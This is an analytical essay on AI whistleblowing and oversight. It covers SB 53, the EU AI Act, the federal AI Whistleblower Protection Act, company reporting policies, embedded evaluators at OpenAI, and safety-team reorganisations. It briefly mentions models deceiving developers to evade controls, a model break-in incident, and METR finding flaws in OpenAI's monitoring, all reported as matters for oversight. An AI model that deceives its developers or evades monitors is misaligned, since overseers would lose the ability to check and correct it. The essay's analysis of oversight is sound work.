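None of the claims about past events has turned out to be false. That is a good record, but it covers only a few claims, and companies hold most of the evidence that could contradict the others.

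Not For Private Gain took its superalignment claim from press reports. Four people later spoke to the *New Yorker*, which gave a more precise figure. If some of them had also talked to the earlier reporters, the later article adds less new support for the claim than it appears to.

The claim about automated research has a similar weakness. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes an outside report that METR published in November on how Anthropic uses AI to significantly speed up model development. METR is independent of the petition, but it presumably relied partly on Anthropic's staff, hundreds of whom had signed it.

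Retaliation is hard to prove even when the timing is suspicious. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

### What companies must now disclose

California's SB 53 has strengthened the weak disclosure duties that *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* criticized. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were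 involved.

The law also forbids these companies from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company's public account of its own practice is therefore somewhat better evidence than it was in 2024.

The public still won't see much of what the state receives. Companies must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Those summaries, incident reports and reports from protected employees are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, state officials must produce annual reports with anonymised totals.

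The definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. It covers deaths or injuries resulting from a loss of control or from someone tampering with or stealing a model. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known injuries, so probably only the deception provision could apply, and OpenAI could dispute that it does. The company might therefore not have had to report an incident that alarmed much of the industry.

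### Who can report a danger safely

SB 53 protects any employee who tells the authorities that a company is breaking the law, for example by ignoring its own framework. But if an employee reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects them only if they are a "covered employee", someone responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls it an open question how many people that includes. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments had narrowed the group.

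LawAI also found that the law leaves out contractors and outside evaluators and caps the fine for retaliation at $10,000, though an employee can sue for damages. Like California's other whistleblower protections, the law doesn't cover an employee who publishes the same facts in an open letter.

Right to Warn's complaint about whistleblower laws was fair for OpenAI's staff in California but too broad for the country as a whole. New York was already an exception when the letter came out. The state's law protects people, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even a danger to one person.

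Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. According to Longterm Wiki, the act's whistleblower protections apply from August 2026.

The United States still has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, although 22 groups had urged the committee's chair to support it (Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). That month, Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) thought the amendment gave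 the proposal its best chance of a vote.

The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues imagined an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They wrote that it is unclear whether current law would protect that person at all.

### The four principles in company policies

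In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a nonprofit that campaigns for such policies, and its co-leader Karl Koch is one of the three people who wrote in support of the federal bill. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one.

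The letter's first principle was that companies should not ban criticism about risks or punish employees for it through their shares. OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism in 2024. The main text of its new policy forbids retaliation but doesn't mention non-disparagement agreements or equity. Anthropic went further in the October 2024 version of its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which promises not to use such agreements to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

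The second principle is an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and both companies have adopted part of it. OpenAI (2026) lets staff report anonymously through its Integrity Line and tells them they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", meaning a government body. But its compliance team decides whether to escalate a safety concern, and the policy offers no channel to independent experts. The principle also covers former employees, whom the policy mentions only in its appendix on EU law.

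The policy also treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. A misconduct report can lead to an investigation in which investigators gather documents and interview witnesses. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which the policy distinguishes from a formal investigation. The policy lists noncompliance with the company's Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it counts an intentional violation of safety policy as misconduct. An employee who reports a skipped test may therefore learn that the right people knew about it, but not whether skipping it was justified.

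SB 53 requires companies to give monthly updates to an employee who reports a danger and quarterly summaries of reports to directors, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. AIWI found neither commitment in OpenAI's policy, though the company may do both in practice. AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations.

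Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 but planned to share more, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The next month it published a policy that covered only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, the hotline provider. Reports went to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, or to the company's president if they were about Kaplan, rather than to an independent body as the signers had asked.

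Neither company has fully adopted the third principle, support for open criticism, including criticism shared with the public and independent experts. OpenAI encourages disagreement inside the company, but its policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the media, as misconduct. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its fuller, unpublished policy protects external reporting.

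The fourth principle, tolerance for publishing confidential information after other channels fail, has been adopted least. When OpenAI announced its policy, it wrote that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. But OpenAI acknowledges in the policy's appendix that EU law may protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act, or who reasonably sees an imminent danger to the public. The demand that Joshua Achiam rejected in 2024 therefore has a limited counterpart in European law.

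Google DeepMind had not published a whistleblowing policy by January 2026, so outsiders could not compare it with any of the four principles. The company may have had a good internal policy, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) noted repeated conflicts at Google between management and staff who raised ethical or scientific objections.

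### METR and the embedded assessors

In October 2026, Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". About two weeks later, METR reported finding several new vulnerabilities while stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four groups that would work inside the company.

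Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected many of the terms:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | One large training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months |
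| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Under its terms with Apollo Research, OpenAI can remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's findings unredacted, and that OpenAI is covering computing costs but not paying Transluce.

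A critical finding that remains after this process will be strong evidence, because OpenAI will have had the chance to correct it. A favourable report will be weaker evidence, because there could be a problem outside the agreed scope or in a model that Transluce can't write about.

The agreements resolve the fear that OpenAI would drop METR, but only partly resolve the fear about access. The assessors will see more than most earlier outside testers, who often received a nearly finished model shortly before release, but less than they would with the employee-like access that Altman had promised. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were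 no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Nobody has shown that the dismissals caused the narrower terms, and Altman may have promised more than OpenAI was ever willing to give. METR's return also does not show that the three were wrong to worry, because their public letter made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to end the relationship.

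Staff who want to raise a concern privately gain little from the arrangement. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These rules give some staff the clearer guidance that Korbak and colleagues asked for, but a frightened employee would probably still rather talk to a journalist or write an anonymous letter.

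### The record of safety team closures

OpenAI has repeatedly closed or reorganised its safety teams since 2024. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) give most of the history:

| Date | Change | How it became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team | Its leaders left, and Jan Leike posted criticism |
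| October 2024 | OpenAI closed the AGI readiness team | Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced his resignation |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded the mission alignment team | Platformer reported it |
| July 2026 | OpenAI put safety and research under one leader | Wired reported a staff memo |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI divided the preparedness team's work among other teams | The *Financial Times* reported it |

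No collective letter was the first to report any of these five changes. If letters had a 50% chance of being first to report each change, they would miss all five only about 3% of the time. Right to Warn doesn't mention the superalignment team, which OpenAI had dissolved weeks earlier. Pacing the Frontier appeared just as the preparedness team's work was moving elsewhere, but doesn't mention the change.

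One person can tell a journalist about a reorganisation in a few minutes, while a group needs time to agree on the text of an open letter. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed a change that affected only seven employees, far too few to prompt a mass petition. The absence of a letter is therefore almost no evidence that a company has left its safety teams alone.

Platformer's June 2024 column on Right to Warn described a cycle in which companies lose enthusiasm for a safety team, dissolve it in a reorganisation after staff speak out, and say that its work is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI's later explanations partly fit this pattern. In July 2026, Mark Chen told staff that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" so that it could influence decisions earlier. OpenAI described the change to its preparedness team as streamlining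 and denied having disbanded it, saying that the leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so they mostly disagree about whether to call the change streamlining or disbanding.

These changes are weak evidence that OpenAI does less safety work. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the preparedness change, and people who assess risks may have more influence if they work alongside the engineers. They may also find it harder to delay a product when they report to the people building it. In early August, OpenAI slowed the development of its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, so at least one safeguard still worked. A better test would compare the staff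 and computing power given to safety work before and after each change, but organisation charts don't show this.

### What evaluators, incident reports and surveys can show

Letters mostly tell outsiders about things that worried someone, while embedded evaluators can also examine cases nobody complained about. With the records of a whole training run, they could count how many required tests the company ran and how many it skipped. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began earlier in development. Apollo stands to benefit if embedded evaluation grows, but the timing supports its argument, since one of the two models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

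Outside access may soon depend less on a company's goodwill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A draft House bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

A year without mandatory incident reports is more reassuring than a year without letters, because staff can choose not to write a letter, but a company that fails to report an incident it must report breaks the law. This assumes that the legal definition covers the incidents people care about and that someone checks whether companies report them. California's annual totals could eventually show whether incidents are becoming more common, but readers won't be able to tell from anonymised figures which company to worry about.

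Neither open letters nor court filings show how many employees have seen a rule broken or are afraid to object. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen employees could estimate both, because it would also reach people who are satisfied or who never sign anything. If 200 employees answered and 20% said they had seen their company skip a required test, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points. The 1,134 signatures on Pacing the Frontier can't be used for such an estimate because the signers aren't a random sample.

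Employees might not trust a survey to stay anonymous, but a variation on a method that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 can protect them even if someone sees their answers. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals little about any one person, but the group's answers still reveal the total:

share who saw a skipped test = 2 × share who answered "yes" − 1

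If 60% answer "yes", the estimate is 20%. The extra privacy makes the result less precise. With 200 respondents, the margin of error grows to about 14 points, and bringing it back to 5.5 would take 1,200 respondents.

Companies could also publish figures from their existing hotlines. AIWI recommends tracking the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often retaliation follows and whether the people who reported were satisfied. Anthropic has informally given METR some information about how staff use its channel, but by December 2025 no AI company had regularly published such figures. An outside body would need to choose the survey questions and publish all the answers, because a company that controlled the survey could leave out embarrassing results.
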